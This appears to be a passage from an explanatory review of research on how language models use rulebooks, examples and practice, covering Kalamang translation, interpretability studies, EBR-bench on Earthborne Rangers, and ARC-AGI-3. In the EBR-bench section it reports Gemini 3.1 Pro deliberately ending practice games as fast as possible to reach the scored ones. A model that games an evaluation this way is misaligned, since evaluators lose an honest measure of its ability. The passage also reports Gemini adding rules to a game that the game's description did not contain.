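| A separate word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |

These scores use chrF++, a version that also takes word order into account, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

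The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book did 3.6 points better for translation into Kalamang, though most of that gap closed when the researchers laid out the sentences more clearly with glosses, which label the meaning of each part of a word.

The explanations alone doubled the score compared with no help. Gemini could have learned some grammar from them, or it could have used the many Kalamang words they mention in passing. A plain word list did better in both directions. Aycock and colleagues could predict a prompt's score from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in it, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that. This is a correlation across a limited number of prompts, so it does not rule out a small benefit from the grammar itself.

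The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some extent. The whole Guarani grammar even lowered the score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while its examples alone left the score almost unchanged at 25.8.

Shaw and colleagues suspected that explanations might matter more for sentences unlike those in the book. They tested this with Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers but little digital text, using general sentences as well as ones about health and humanitarian aid. Translated examples were still the most useful material. The grammar helped, but was not enough by itself. They also describe a study of 16 languages by Hus and Anastasopoulos, in which GPT-4 Turbo, given a dictionary and example sentences, did better without the full grammar book in all but three cases.

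### Can a model learn to use the grammar?

In a 2025 study by Marmonier and colleagues, models learned invented languages from grammatical descriptions to a measurable extent but had trouble with complex rules, according to *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026).

Šnajdr and colleagues tried to train this ability directly. Each of their prompts contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. The model, Qwen3-4B, reasoned about this material and then translated a sentence, and its reward was the chrF score of the translation. The researchers then tested it on five languages that were unrelated to those it had trained on:

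| Version of Qwen3-4B | Languages it trained on (Romansh) | Five new languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned on correct translations | 60 | 9 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 |

Fine-tuning taught the model particular languages and made it worse at using reference material for new ones. Reinforcement learning taught it a more general skill, much as practice on hidden-rule puzzles taught a related model to use the rule cards in *Witness*. But the prompts mixed all three kinds of material, so these scores do not show how much the model learned from the grammatical explanations.

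Aycock and colleagues also tried tasks in which grammar should matter more than vocabulary, including picking a real Kalamang sentence over a scrambled copy and writing the glosses. The best prompt for both combined the book's examples with a long list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order. On the glosses, however, the list raised accuracy only from 45.4% to 46.1% on 97 test sentences, which is weak evidence that the model used the grammar.

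### Why the result may not carry over to games

A model translating into an unfamiliar language needs thousands of facts about individual words, which general grammar rules do not supply. Many games instead have a few rules that each affect every episode. In *ICLWorld*, for example, success on the computer tasks depended largely on one written rule. The Kalamang book was also written for linguists rather than learners, so it is closer to a game's technical specification than to its manual. The dispute is good evidence that examples can contain most of the useful information in a document, but it does not show that models generally ignore explanations.

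If a model learns more from examples than from rules, another option is to turn the rules into examples. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) does this with grammar books. Its software extracts linguistic information from a book and substitutes words in existing sentences according to the rules to produce new translated pairs for training. For Kalamang, the extra sentences raised scores by an average of 2.0 points across 32 configurations, and by 8.8 points in the best one. A quarter of the configurations brought no improvement, and the method rarely helped for another language, Mandan. A game designer could similarly write a few sample moves for each rule in a manual.

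### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

One theory of in-context learning treats the prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, list it among several competing accounts and cite a 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues for it. The theory applies Bayes' rule:

P(task | demonstrations) ∝ P(task) × P(demonstrations | task)

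P(task) is the prior, how probable the task seems before the model reads any demonstrations. It reflects how often similar tasks occurred in training. P(demonstrations | task) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these demonstrations if this is the task. The left side is the posterior, how probable the task seems after the model reads the demonstrations.

Take a simpler version of the key game with a red door and a blue door, where one colour always wins. Suppose red was right in 90% of similar games in training. The prior is then 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue. Suppose also that experts go to the right door 95% of the time. A demonstration that ends at the blue door has a likelihood of 0.95 if blue is right and 0.05 if red is right. If the demonstrations are independent, the player multiplies by these numbers once for each:

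| Demonstrations that end at the blue door | Red: prior × likelihood | Blue: prior × likelihood | Belief in blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225 | 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.09025 | 0.98 |

After one demonstration, the player's belief in blue is 0.095 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.68. The player leans towards blue but still has good reason to doubt it. A second demonstration makes the player nearly certain of blue.

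A written rule can do the same in one step. Suppose the player reads in the manual that the blue door wins, and manuals are wrong about such things once in a thousand times. The weight for blue is 0.1 × 0.999 and the weight for red is 0.9 × 0.001, so the belief in blue rises to 0.99, which is higher than after two demonstrations. If manuals were right only 80% of the time, the same sentence would raise the belief only to 0.31, and the player should still choose red.

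A model's trust in its instructions matters as much as their content. This may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro added common-sense rules to a trading game whose description omitted them. If the model's training strongly favoured those rules, their absence from the description may not have been enough evidence against them.

The formula also shows that demonstrations cannot help a model choose between two rules when they fit both equally well. This was true of the single win in the original key game, so the likelihoods cancel out and the choice between the rules depends only on the prior. A hundred more wins with the key in the bottom row would not change that, but one sentence in the manual could distinguish the rules.

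### Where the Bayesian account fails

Under Bayes' rule, a few demonstrations can overcome a small prior. If the blue door had a prior of one in a million, five demonstrations like those above would make it more likely than not. But no number of demonstrations can raise a prior of zero. The theory therefore works best when a prompt helps a model identify a task that its training already covered, and explains much less when the task is new.

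In practice, it is hard to say which tasks have no prior support. Suppose the winning door depends on whether the player has made an odd or even number of moves since lifting the key. Perhaps no game in the model's training data had this rule, but the data probably included counting, odd numbers and doors. If the model can combine these into a candidate rule, demonstrations can support that rule. The formula compares existing candidates and does not explain how a network builds a new one.

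The Bayesian theory also fits some of the evidence on demonstrations poorly. An extra relevant demonstration should not make an ideal Bayesian player worse on average, yet it often made play worse in LMAct. The theory describes what a good learner would conclude from the evidence, but a real network can lose track of evidence in a long prompt or fail to act on its conclusion.

### Do rules and examples produce the same internal state?

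In the Bayesian account, an instruction and a demonstration can lead to the same belief about the task. If a network worked this way, both might produce the same pattern of internal activity. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues looked for such a pattern in small open models, mainly versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, 2025).

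They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. A prompt could present the task with examples ("Japan, Tokyo; Chile, Santiago") or with an instruction to map each country to its capital. They then looked for the parts of the network that carried information about the task. The main candidates were attention heads, components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. For examples, the method works as follows:

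1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples and record the average output of every attention head.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Restore the recorded output of one head at a time, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.
4. Add up the recorded outputs of the 20 most helpful heads. The sum is called a function vector.
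5. Add this vector to the network's activity while it reads a prompt that does not reveal the task. If the model now performs the task, the vector carries information about it.

To get vectors from instructions, the researchers replaced the shuffled examples with unrelated text or with instructions for other tasks. The resulting vectors worked, and in the best models they raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on questions that came with no instruction or examples.

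But the two kinds of prompt relied mostly on different heads. Their top-20 lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Even four is more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share less than one on average. Models therefore seem to process instructions and examples through partly overlapping mechanisms.

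Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carried different information. However, adding the same vector twice helped about as much in some models, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

Models also seem to learn to use instructions later than examples. Vectors from examples worked well even in models that had only learned to predict text, but vectors from instructions usually worked much better after post-training, which teaches a model to follow requests. In the OLMo 2 models, which the researchers could examine at several stages, most of this improvement came from training on sample answers and on human preferences, and little came from the final round of reinforcement learning.

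These findings give some support to the common practice of putting both rules and examples in a prompt. However, they come from short questions with short answers, not from games in which a model must apply a rule for hundreds of steps. Davidson and colleagues also point out that they tested only one way of finding task representations, so they may have missed one that instructions and demonstrations share.

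### Copying the nearest example or combining information

A model can get the right answer from examples by copying the most similar one, or by working out what each part of the examples means and combining the parts. Both methods give the same answer in most tests, but Yang and colleagues designed one in which the answers differ and ran it on 17 open models from the Pythia, OLMo, Qwen and Gemma families.

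Each prompt defines a small invented language. In one, the ending *-il* means small, *-or* means big, *-um* means one and *-nak* means many. The prompt then shows three of the four possible combinations on made-up words:

- small, one: *gib-il-um*
- small, many: *vok-il-nak*
- big, one: *zud-or-um*

The model has to give the form of *wug* that means "big" and "many". It gets *wug-or-nak* if it combines the definitions, but *wug-or-um* if it copies the endings of the nearest example, *zud-or-um*. The words and endings change in every prompt, so the model cannot rely on memory.

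The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to these two answers:

P(copy) = p_copied / (p_copied + p_correct)

Six of the 17 models strongly preferred the copied answer (P(copy) ≥ 0.7), eight strongly preferred the correct one (P(copy) ≤ 0.3), and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions.

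Yang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to selected words when it answered, to find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer. In models that copied, blocking the ending *-um* in the nearest example had a larger effect than blocking the word "many" in the question. In models that combined, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking *-um*. The copying models had still processed the question. When the researchers changed the internal representation of the requested word, even the Pythia models switched to the matching combination if the prompt had already shown it, but they rarely built one that it had not shown.

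In the key game, too, a player could win many episodes just by copying the nearest demonstration, so a high success rate would not show that the player had combined information.

### How the ability to combine develops

Yang and colleagues also tested models at different points in training. OLMo-2-7B went through these stages:

| Training text read so far | What changed |
|---|---|
| 336 to 630 billion tokens | The requested word began to affect the answer more than the nearest example did |
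| About 1.5 trillion | The model began to pick the correct form from four options more often than chance |
| About 3.6 trillion | The model could write the correct form without any options |

For a long time, the model responded to the right part of the prompt while its accuracy was no better than guessing. Of sixteen other series of training checkpoints, four ended clearly above chance, one partly so, and eleven never rose above chance.

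The researchers then tried to teach the skill. Training SmolLM2-1.7B on more ordinary text that contained definitions did not help. Discouraging attention to the nearest example in a smaller version of the model weakened its preference for the copied answer but did not enable it to produce the correct one. They succeeded by replacing 3% of the training text with invented documents that defined endings and then asked for words that used them. P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero, and the model learned to write the correct form almost every time.

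The new skill was narrow. Similar training on five larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, did not reliably improve results on other tests of combining instructions. A different set of exercises, with questions about definitions in rewritten real documents, improved SmolLM2's accuracy by up to 17.6 percentage points when prompts gave made-up names to categories, but did not help on the test with word endings.

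This suggests that models may differ so much in how they use a manual partly because reading a definition and applying it are several skills that training develops separately. The evidence comes from one artificial task, and the training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. These results do not show how often the largest current models copy when they should combine.

### Information that a model encodes but does not use

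A model may also learn the structure of an environment from its context and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this by placing unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", on the squares of a grid. The model read only the sequence of words along a random walk that moved through the grid one square at a time.

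The researchers first looked inside four open models, OLMo 2 13B and three versions of Gemma 3. They compared the distance between a model's representations of two words with the distance between those words on the grid. As the walk got longer, the two distances generally became more closely related, as if the models had formed something like a map of the grid. "City" and its neighbours on the grid came to have similar representations, although their ordinary meanings were unrelated.

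The models' internal map was equally accurate with both prompts, but they were much worse at using it when they had to answer in a reply to a user. A model reliably named a word from a neighbouring square when the prompt let it continue the walk directly, but often failed when the walk was part of a user's message and it had to give the next word in its reply. The two prompts differed by only a few tokens.

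In a second test, the models had to apply a new rule to the map. After the walk, the prompt listed up to ten pairs of words that followed the rule. For example, the second word might always be two squares below the first. The model then had to complete a new pair. On a 4 × 4 grid, the open models got about 40% right at best. For a rule that moved only one square down, this is only slightly better than picking any word that had appeared next to the first one, which would be right 33% of the time.

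The models had less trouble when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word. Some then completed more than 75% of the pairs on the same grid, so they could usually work out the rule from the examples. The representations of the words also matched the grid less well in the example pairs, when the model needed to use the grid, than they had during the walk.

Scores on tests such as CL-bench cannot show whether a model never took in a piece of information or took it in but did not use it. Lepori and colleagues could tell the difference because they had access to the networks' internal activity.

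They could not do this for closed models, so they judged GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 only by their answers. These models reason in writing before they respond. They did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids, even after a walk of 1,500 words. With written coordinates, both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly. They often, but not always, recognised that a walk came from a grid of a certain size, and the test did not require them to place each word correctly.

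Gemini, then, had more trouble building a usable map from the walk than applying the rule. It is not known whether newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have the same difficulty. A description of the hidden layout also improved the closed models' results, so written help could be useful without including the whole map.

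## Adding practice to the rulebook

Reading a rulebook teaches a player what the rules allow, but little about which strategies work. Rulebooks also leave out facts. The Crafter paper, for example, doesn't state how much wood a pickaxe needs. Practice can teach both the strategies and the missing facts, but a model with fixed weights benefits from it only if the harness carries information from one episode to the next.

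In a short game, the harness can keep the whole history in the context. A long game won't fit, so the agent reads the rules, plays, and records what it has learned in a file. It can reopen these notes after compaction. In the next episode it reads them again and, ideally, plays better. ARC Prize's standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 also lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

The agent can go wrong at any point in this loop. It may never try the action that would have taught it something. It may draw a false lesson, like the player in the key game who decided that door `B` was a trap. Or it may write down the right lesson but not change how it plays.

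### What is worth writing down

Cai and colleagues divide what an agent can know about an environment into three kinds. General rules hold everywhere in the environment. Task guidance explains how to reach a particular goal. Instance facts are details of one particular world, such as the locations of its objects. The table gives examples from the key game and from Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness.

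| Kind of knowledge | Key game | Earthborne Rangers |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | The key opens only the door in the row where it started | A day ends when the player's deck runs out |
| Task guidance | Note the key's row before lifting it | Deal with threats before pursuing an objective |
| Fact about one instance | The key is in the top row | Where a particular mission begins |

A rulebook contains the first kind and perhaps some of the second. To find the third, someone has to explore.

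Cai and colleagues' method, AutoContext, does this exploring before the agent receives any task. It keeps a to-do list arranged in trees, where following up one item can add others beneath it. For instance, opening a door may reveal a room with three containers to search. The system repeatedly picks an item, acts on it, and extracts facts from what it observes. This produces a document that other agents can read when they work on tasks in the same world. DeepSeek-V3's large improvement in the text adventure came from such a document.

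The exploration takes time, so it is worthwhile only if agents use the document often enough. Even an accurate document is wasted on a world that agents visit only once. If exploring a world takes 300 steps and the document saves 15 steps per task, the system recovers those steps after 20 tasks.

An agent can also check facts of this kind relatively easily, by opening the container and looking, but advice is harder to test. Suppose one deck in a card game scores two points more than another on average, but scores with either deck have a standard deviation of two points. If the agent plays each deck once, the worse deck will score higher about a quarter of the time. If the agent trusts that result, it will write down bad advice and may never play the better deck again.

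### A board game with its rulebook

The most detailed experiment on practice with a rulebook is EBR-bench, by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which models play Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and take notes. According to *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably have not memorised it, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that reads pictures poorly can still play. The game also requires planning at two levels, since the player builds a deck before starting and then has to use it well each turn.

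The full game lasts 20 to 25 in-game days. The benchmark uses only the first five, which take an experienced player two to four hours. A player can complete up to 21 objectives in those five days, a mix of missions, rewards and notable story events. The agent is told that the objectives exist but has to discover what they are.

A standard run consists of ten playthroughs, eight for learning followed by two that count. The agent has this information from the start, so it can use the first eight to experiment. The run's "topline" score is the better of the last two results. Researchers now repeat each run five times per model.

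The agent begins with a good deal of help:

- Its system prompt contains a shortened rulebook, the scoring method and instructions for using the software.
- It can open the full rulebook, a glossary of rules and a guide to differences between the printed and digital games.
- It can look up any card and view the map. For models that have trouble with pictures, a text tool finds routes.
- It can read and edit a folder of notes, which is its only means of keeping specific information across compactions.

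Models go through several compactions in a single playthrough. They can reopen the rulebook at any time, so the rules are less likely to be lost than in the coding experiments by Salle and colleagues, where they existed only in the opening prompt. But a model that learns a card is useful and doesn't write this down may have to learn it again a few hours later.

### Why fatigue limits the score

Most of the models' tactical mistakes involve fatigue, which resembles damage in other games. When a player suffers fatigue, cards move from the top of the deck to a separate stack. The player also draws new cards from this deck, and the day ends when it runs out. Each point of fatigue therefore reduces the player's health, resources and remaining time.

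Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue if the player leaves them alone. Experts neutralise them cheaply and then pursue objectives with the cards they have left. The models often went straight for the objectives and took the damage, as Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
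| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula. The player's deck has 24 cards, and if f is the average fatigue per round, then

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

The 1 is presumably the card the player draws each round. Over five days, the expert gets about 75 rounds, while the two models get 39 and the random player gets 27. A model with half as many rounds as an expert has far fewer chances to travel and complete missions, however well it chooses them.

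The formula also suggests why an agent might find this hard to learn from its results. Cutting fatigue from 3.5 to 2.5 adds only about one and a half rounds to a day, while cutting it from 1.6 to 0.6 adds nearly six. A poor player who becomes somewhat more careful therefore gains little, and may conclude that caution isn't worth giving up cards for.

### July 2026: no improvement with practice

The first results, published on 1 July 2026, covered runs of 10 or 30 playthroughs. At that time, the last fifth of each run counted towards the score. In runs of 30, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did about as well at the end as at the beginning. They did far worse than an experienced player who reached 20 objectives.

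The models started fairly well. Epoch AI guessed that people new to the game would complete between zero and eight objectives on their first attempt, mostly at the lower end, and expected the models to beat many of them. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. Similarly, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that win rates at that card game have risen above 90% on the easiest setting, but a rise from one model to the next doesn't show that any of them learns while playing.

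Part of the problem was that the agents rarely tried anything new. Players choose among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. The choice matters because the strongest deck might allow twice the maximum score of the weakest. Yet each model used its most common type in 50% to 100% of its practice playthroughs. Older models explored more, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 trying four to five times as many decks as Claude Opus 4.8.

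In a short run, an agent had only eight practice playthroughs, enough to try at most a quarter of the 32 deck types once each. It could learn little about a deck from one attempt. In runs of 30 playthroughs, agents had 24 for practice, so the lack of variety in their decks is harder to justify. Gemini 3.1 Pro even wasted some of its practice by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

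The researchers also tried letting agents run code, and replaced their simple harness with Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents. Neither change made a significant difference in these informal tests.

The first results came from one to three runs per model, too few to rule out a small improvement. Later in July, the researchers increased the number to at least ten and still found no model that clearly benefited from practice.

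### What a strategy guide added

An agent may fail to improve because it can't discover good advice or because it can't follow that advice. To find out which, the researchers gave the models a strategy guide with all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of, so the models no longer had to work out their own lessons.

With the guide, it completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, depending on the model, and remained well below the expert. Poor discovery was therefore only part of the problem. The models also struggled to apply the advice they were given, much as GPT-4 had struggled to apply its notes on Crafter when it had to choose an action immediately.

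On 27 July, the researchers replaced the guide with a more detailed one that recommended a specific deck and listed explicit steps for achieving a high score. Epoch AI updated the original article to note that this guide had a larger effect, but did not give a figure.

The two guides test different abilities. With the first, an agent has to turn a principle such as "avoid fatigue" into hundreds of decisions about individual cards. The second guide makes many of those decisions in advance, and Epoch AI calls it an "answer sheet". It contains more facts about this five-day segment, so it would probably help less in the rest of the campaign. The second guide's larger effect shows that the models could use specific instructions better than the first experiment suggested, but it is weaker evidence that they could use general strategy.

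### Measuring what practice adds

A high score after ten playthroughs can come from practice or from playing well to begin with. To tell these apart, the researchers introduced a learning score at the end of July. They run the model again with only two playthroughs and tell it to score as high as possible straight away. Then they subtract:

AI learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a long run − best of two in a short run

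Both terms take the better of two results, so the advantage of having two chances should roughly cancel out. The short run still allows notes and compaction, and the agent can apply lessons from its first game to its second. The score therefore excludes what the agent learns in those two games and measures what the additional practice adds.

People can't take this test, because nobody can forget eight playthroughs and start again. For them, the researchers compare the beginning and end of the same run:

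human learning score = best of the last two playthroughs − best of the first two

The two versions can give very different results for the same player. Suppose an agent plays seriously in a short run and completes six objectives, then eight. In a long run, it experiments at first and completes four, then five, but finishes with nine, then ten. Its AI learning score is 10 − 8 = 2, but the human method would give 10 − 5 = 5 because the early experiments lower its starting score.

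The human scores may therefore overstate learning. Epoch AI doubts the effect is large. The game is hard to learn, so first scores would probably be low anyway, and a review of the recorded games found no players who treated the early playthroughs as throwaways.

Neither version accounts for the maximum of 21 objectives. A player that begins with 18 can gain at most three, while one that begins with five can gain up to 16. A small learning score can therefore mean either that the player learned little or that it started near the maximum.

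*Continual Learning Bench*, which is unrelated to CL-bench, instead compares agents with and without memory, as Li and colleagues did. In the results summarised by An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement (*Continual Learning Bench*, 2026), plain in-context learning did better than dedicated memory products. Comparing against an agent without memory isolates the effect of memory more cleanly than the learning score does. This would be hard to do in Earthborne Rangers, because a single playthrough is too long for a model to finish without compaction.

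### How people did

Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, 15 people played under nearly the same conditions as the models. They came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and their experience with the game varied. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for a score of at least 10 objectives and a 50% bonus for at least 15. The researchers labelled the lower threshold "better than AI", which suggests that the models were scoring below 10 at the time.

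The participants used a text interface built on the same game engine, with boxes and colours to make it bearable for people. They had the same information as the models as far as possible, and the researchers strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. Like the models, they had ten playthroughs, but they could stop early if they announced beforehand that their next two playthroughs would count. Two people dropped out, leaving 13 in the published data.

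The best human score so far is a perfect 21. The average human score is a less reliable benchmark because the thirteen participants were volunteers from the creators' own circles rather than a random sample, and some already knew the game. Prior experience raises a person's starting score, which leaves less room to improve with practice.

### One powerful card

The next large change in the results came from a new model, GPT-6 Astra. With it, frontier models began to beat the median participant on average and occasionally match the best one. The model scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's profile page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers.

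The card lets a player bypass much of what makes the game difficult, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. A player who uses it well gets past the limit that had held back earlier models. Those models had played the card too, but unlike the best human participant, none had worked out how to get the most from it.

On 22 September, the researchers banned the card, removing it from the game and all the reference material so that agents no longer encounter it. Epoch AI accepts that using the card was legitimate, but argues that the benchmark should measure a broad ability to learn the game rather than the ability to find "one weird trick".

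If the card is allowed, a player can score 21 without managing fatigue or planning its route, so the benchmark can't measure whether it has learned to do either. Banning the card may underestimate players who discover its power when others overlook it, since practice with an unfamiliar game should produce such discoveries. But an agent could also have found the trick by reading the card closely before its first game, and a perfect score alone doesn't show which happened.

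The ban also complicates comparisons with older models, most of which played with the card. The researchers reran several frontier or near-frontier models without it, and the models' scores did not change significantly. This fits the observation that only GPT-6 Astra had fully exploited the card. GPT-6 Astra's published score now comes from games without it.

### Does the setup hold models back?

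At the end of July, Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI had hired, reviewed the first version of the benchmark. It praised the design of the game tasks and found one bug in the game engine, which the researchers fixed in August. It concluded that the benchmark "may measure continual learning", but its main criticism was that the benchmark weakens itself by under-eliciting, or failing to bring out abilities the models have.

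The auditors pointed to the notes. Agents left contradictions uncorrected and often filled their files with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. A note such as "took heavy damage near the river on day 2" records an event but doesn't tell the next player what to do. The audit suggested several changes:

| Suggestion | Response |
|---|---|
| Test agents without notes or compaction, to see what each contributes | Compared long runs with two-playthrough runs instead |
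| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because organising notes is part of the ability under test |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then dropped them because they cost much more and had little effect |
| Warn agents before compaction and schedule it at natural breaks in the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is part of the ability under test |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined, because real users would have each company's own method |

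Much of this disagreement is about what the benchmark is for. Someone who wants to know how much a model could learn with the best possible support should follow the auditors' advice. Epoch AI mainly wants to know how well models learn with the simple tools they are likely to have, and concedes that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most they could learn.

The researchers' own tests of compaction give the auditors some support. In August, they compared runs that compacted the context at 250,000 tokens with runs that waited until it was nearly full. The differences below are converted from percentages into objectives:

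| Model | Effect of compacting at 250,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +2.8 objectives |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −2.5 |

Changing the point at which the history is compacted affected GPT-5.5's play about as much as giving it a strategy guide. Keeping more of the history made its play worse, perhaps because old turns distracted it from the current one. Claude Fable 5 made better use of a long context. The researchers now compact the history at 250,000 tokens for every model except those in the Fable series.

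The decision not to test agents without notes also makes it unclear what produces a positive learning score, since both notes and compaction summaries can carry lessons forward. Epoch AI reports that more capable models write better notes and have higher learning scores. This is consistent with better notes leading to more learning, but a more capable model might also improve because it explores more sensibly or follows the same notes more closely.

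In September, the researchers added an optional harness that may help with exploration. A head agent can direct up to four subagents, each playing its own game, and send them messages. The researchers wanted to see whether agents that kept repeating one strategy would try others if they could divide the work. The scored games stay locked until all the practice games are over. This harness is not the default, so results with it don't enter the public ranking.

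### Practice begins to help

When the auditors reviewed the benchmark, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives in one experimental setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed 2 to 3 more.

With only a few runs per model, the smaller gains are uncertain. If the best-of-two score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two objectives, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3. A gain of 2 could easily be partly luck, but a gain of 5 would be almost four standard errors from zero.

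These gains from practice show that the setup doesn't prevent models from learning altogether, which answers one part of the audit. How much more they would learn with better support remains open.

In the newest results, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. As the title indicates, practice now helps the best models nearly as much as it helps people on this benchmark. In July, the same organisation had found no learning.

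The word "first" seems inconsistent with the earlier gain by Claude Opus 5.5. One possible explanation is that its 5 extra objectives came from a non-default setting, such as the one with subagents or the one that still allows the powerful card.

The comparison with people also depends on how the researchers measured learning. If they used the two learning scores described above, some people may appear to have learned more than they did because they experimented in their first games. Participants who already knew the game have the opposite effect, since they had less left to learn. A model that gains as much as a person may still finish with a higher or lower score, depending on its starting score.

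### Practice in other environments

A different experiment found a much wider gap between people and agents. Yingying Guo and four colleagues had 32 students play 709 matches of three competitive games, then tested four kinds of "self-evolving" AI agents, which try to improve from their own experience, in the same way. The researchers looked at how players chose their moves instead of counting wins. Fukai (2026) reports in *Guo ら*, a digest in Japanese, that within about ten matches people generally moved away from whatever brought the largest immediate gain and began to think ahead. By the measures chosen for each game, 29 of the 32 students improved.

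The agents' improvements were short-lived. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected on their games but could not turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played. This resembles the knowing-doing gap, which could also explain why the first strategy guide helped so little in Earthborne Rangers. The study appeared in August 2026, before the models that now benefit from practice in EBR-bench, so the newest models may have partly overcome this weakness.

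EdgeBench, which Doubao (2026) introduced in July, examines practice over much longer periods. It has 134 tasks, ranging from mathematics and software to games. Experts would need an average of 57 hours per task, compared with roughly 20 to 40 hours for ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. Agents work for at least 12 hours, sometimes more than 72, and receive feedback they can use to improve as they work.

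EdgeBench examines whether learning from an environment follows a regular curve, like the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the data and computing power used in its training. A learning curve plots an agent's score against the experience it has gathered. EBR-bench's learning score compares only two amounts of practice, so it can give the same score to an agent that improves quickly and then stalls after three games and one that is still improving after ten. A learning curve can show this difference, which matters because only the second agent would be worth giving more time.

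Eight of the tasks are games and simulators, including the dungeon game NetHack and the strategy game Wesnoth. Each run generates a different world, so notes about where things were in the last game are of little use in the next. To improve at NetHack across many games, an agent has to write notes that remain true in a dungeon it hasn't seen. In Earthborne Rangers, by contrast, an agent replays the same five days and can benefit from remembering where a mission begins.

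## Working out the rules when no manual is given

A player without a manual has to use moves to find out what the controls do, how objects behave and what counts as winning, whereas a player of Earthborne Rangers can reopen the rulebook at any time. A manual saves at least those moves, and it helps much more if the player would never have found the rules. In *DiG-bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 51 more games with a description of the rules than without one.

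### Learning from experiments

In the version of the key game with no help, the player sees only the screen and four numbered actions. Suppose it tries action 1 and the `@` moves up one square. Action 1 might mean "up", or it might mean "one step closer to `k`". Trying it again doesn't show which, because the next square up is also closer to `k`.

The `@` is now in the top row, just to the left of `k`. If action 1 means "up", the wall will block the move, but if it means "closer to `k`", the `@` will step right. The player tries action 1 a third time and nothing moves, which rules out "closer to `k`".

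The player has probed the environment, formed hypotheses, worked out what each one predicts and found a test for which the predictions differ. Once its hypotheses seem reliable enough, it can use them to plan a route, and every move tests them again. A player with the manual can start at the planning stage.

Experiments can use up moves without bringing the player closer to winning, as the third press did, or lose the game, as stepping on `x` would. A good player looks for quick, safe tests that rule out many possible rules, and knows when to stop testing.

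### A benchmark without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests this whole cycle. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the benchmark has 135 turn-based games made by an in-house studio. On each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. Each game uses a selection of five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers only how to reply.

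The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The player can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, shapes can rotate and some things pursue goals.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what it learned earlier, so a misunderstanding that does no harm in the first level can ruin the player's attempt at the third.

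Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models but does not publish them. The last 55 are for a competition and stay fully private. The private games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all.

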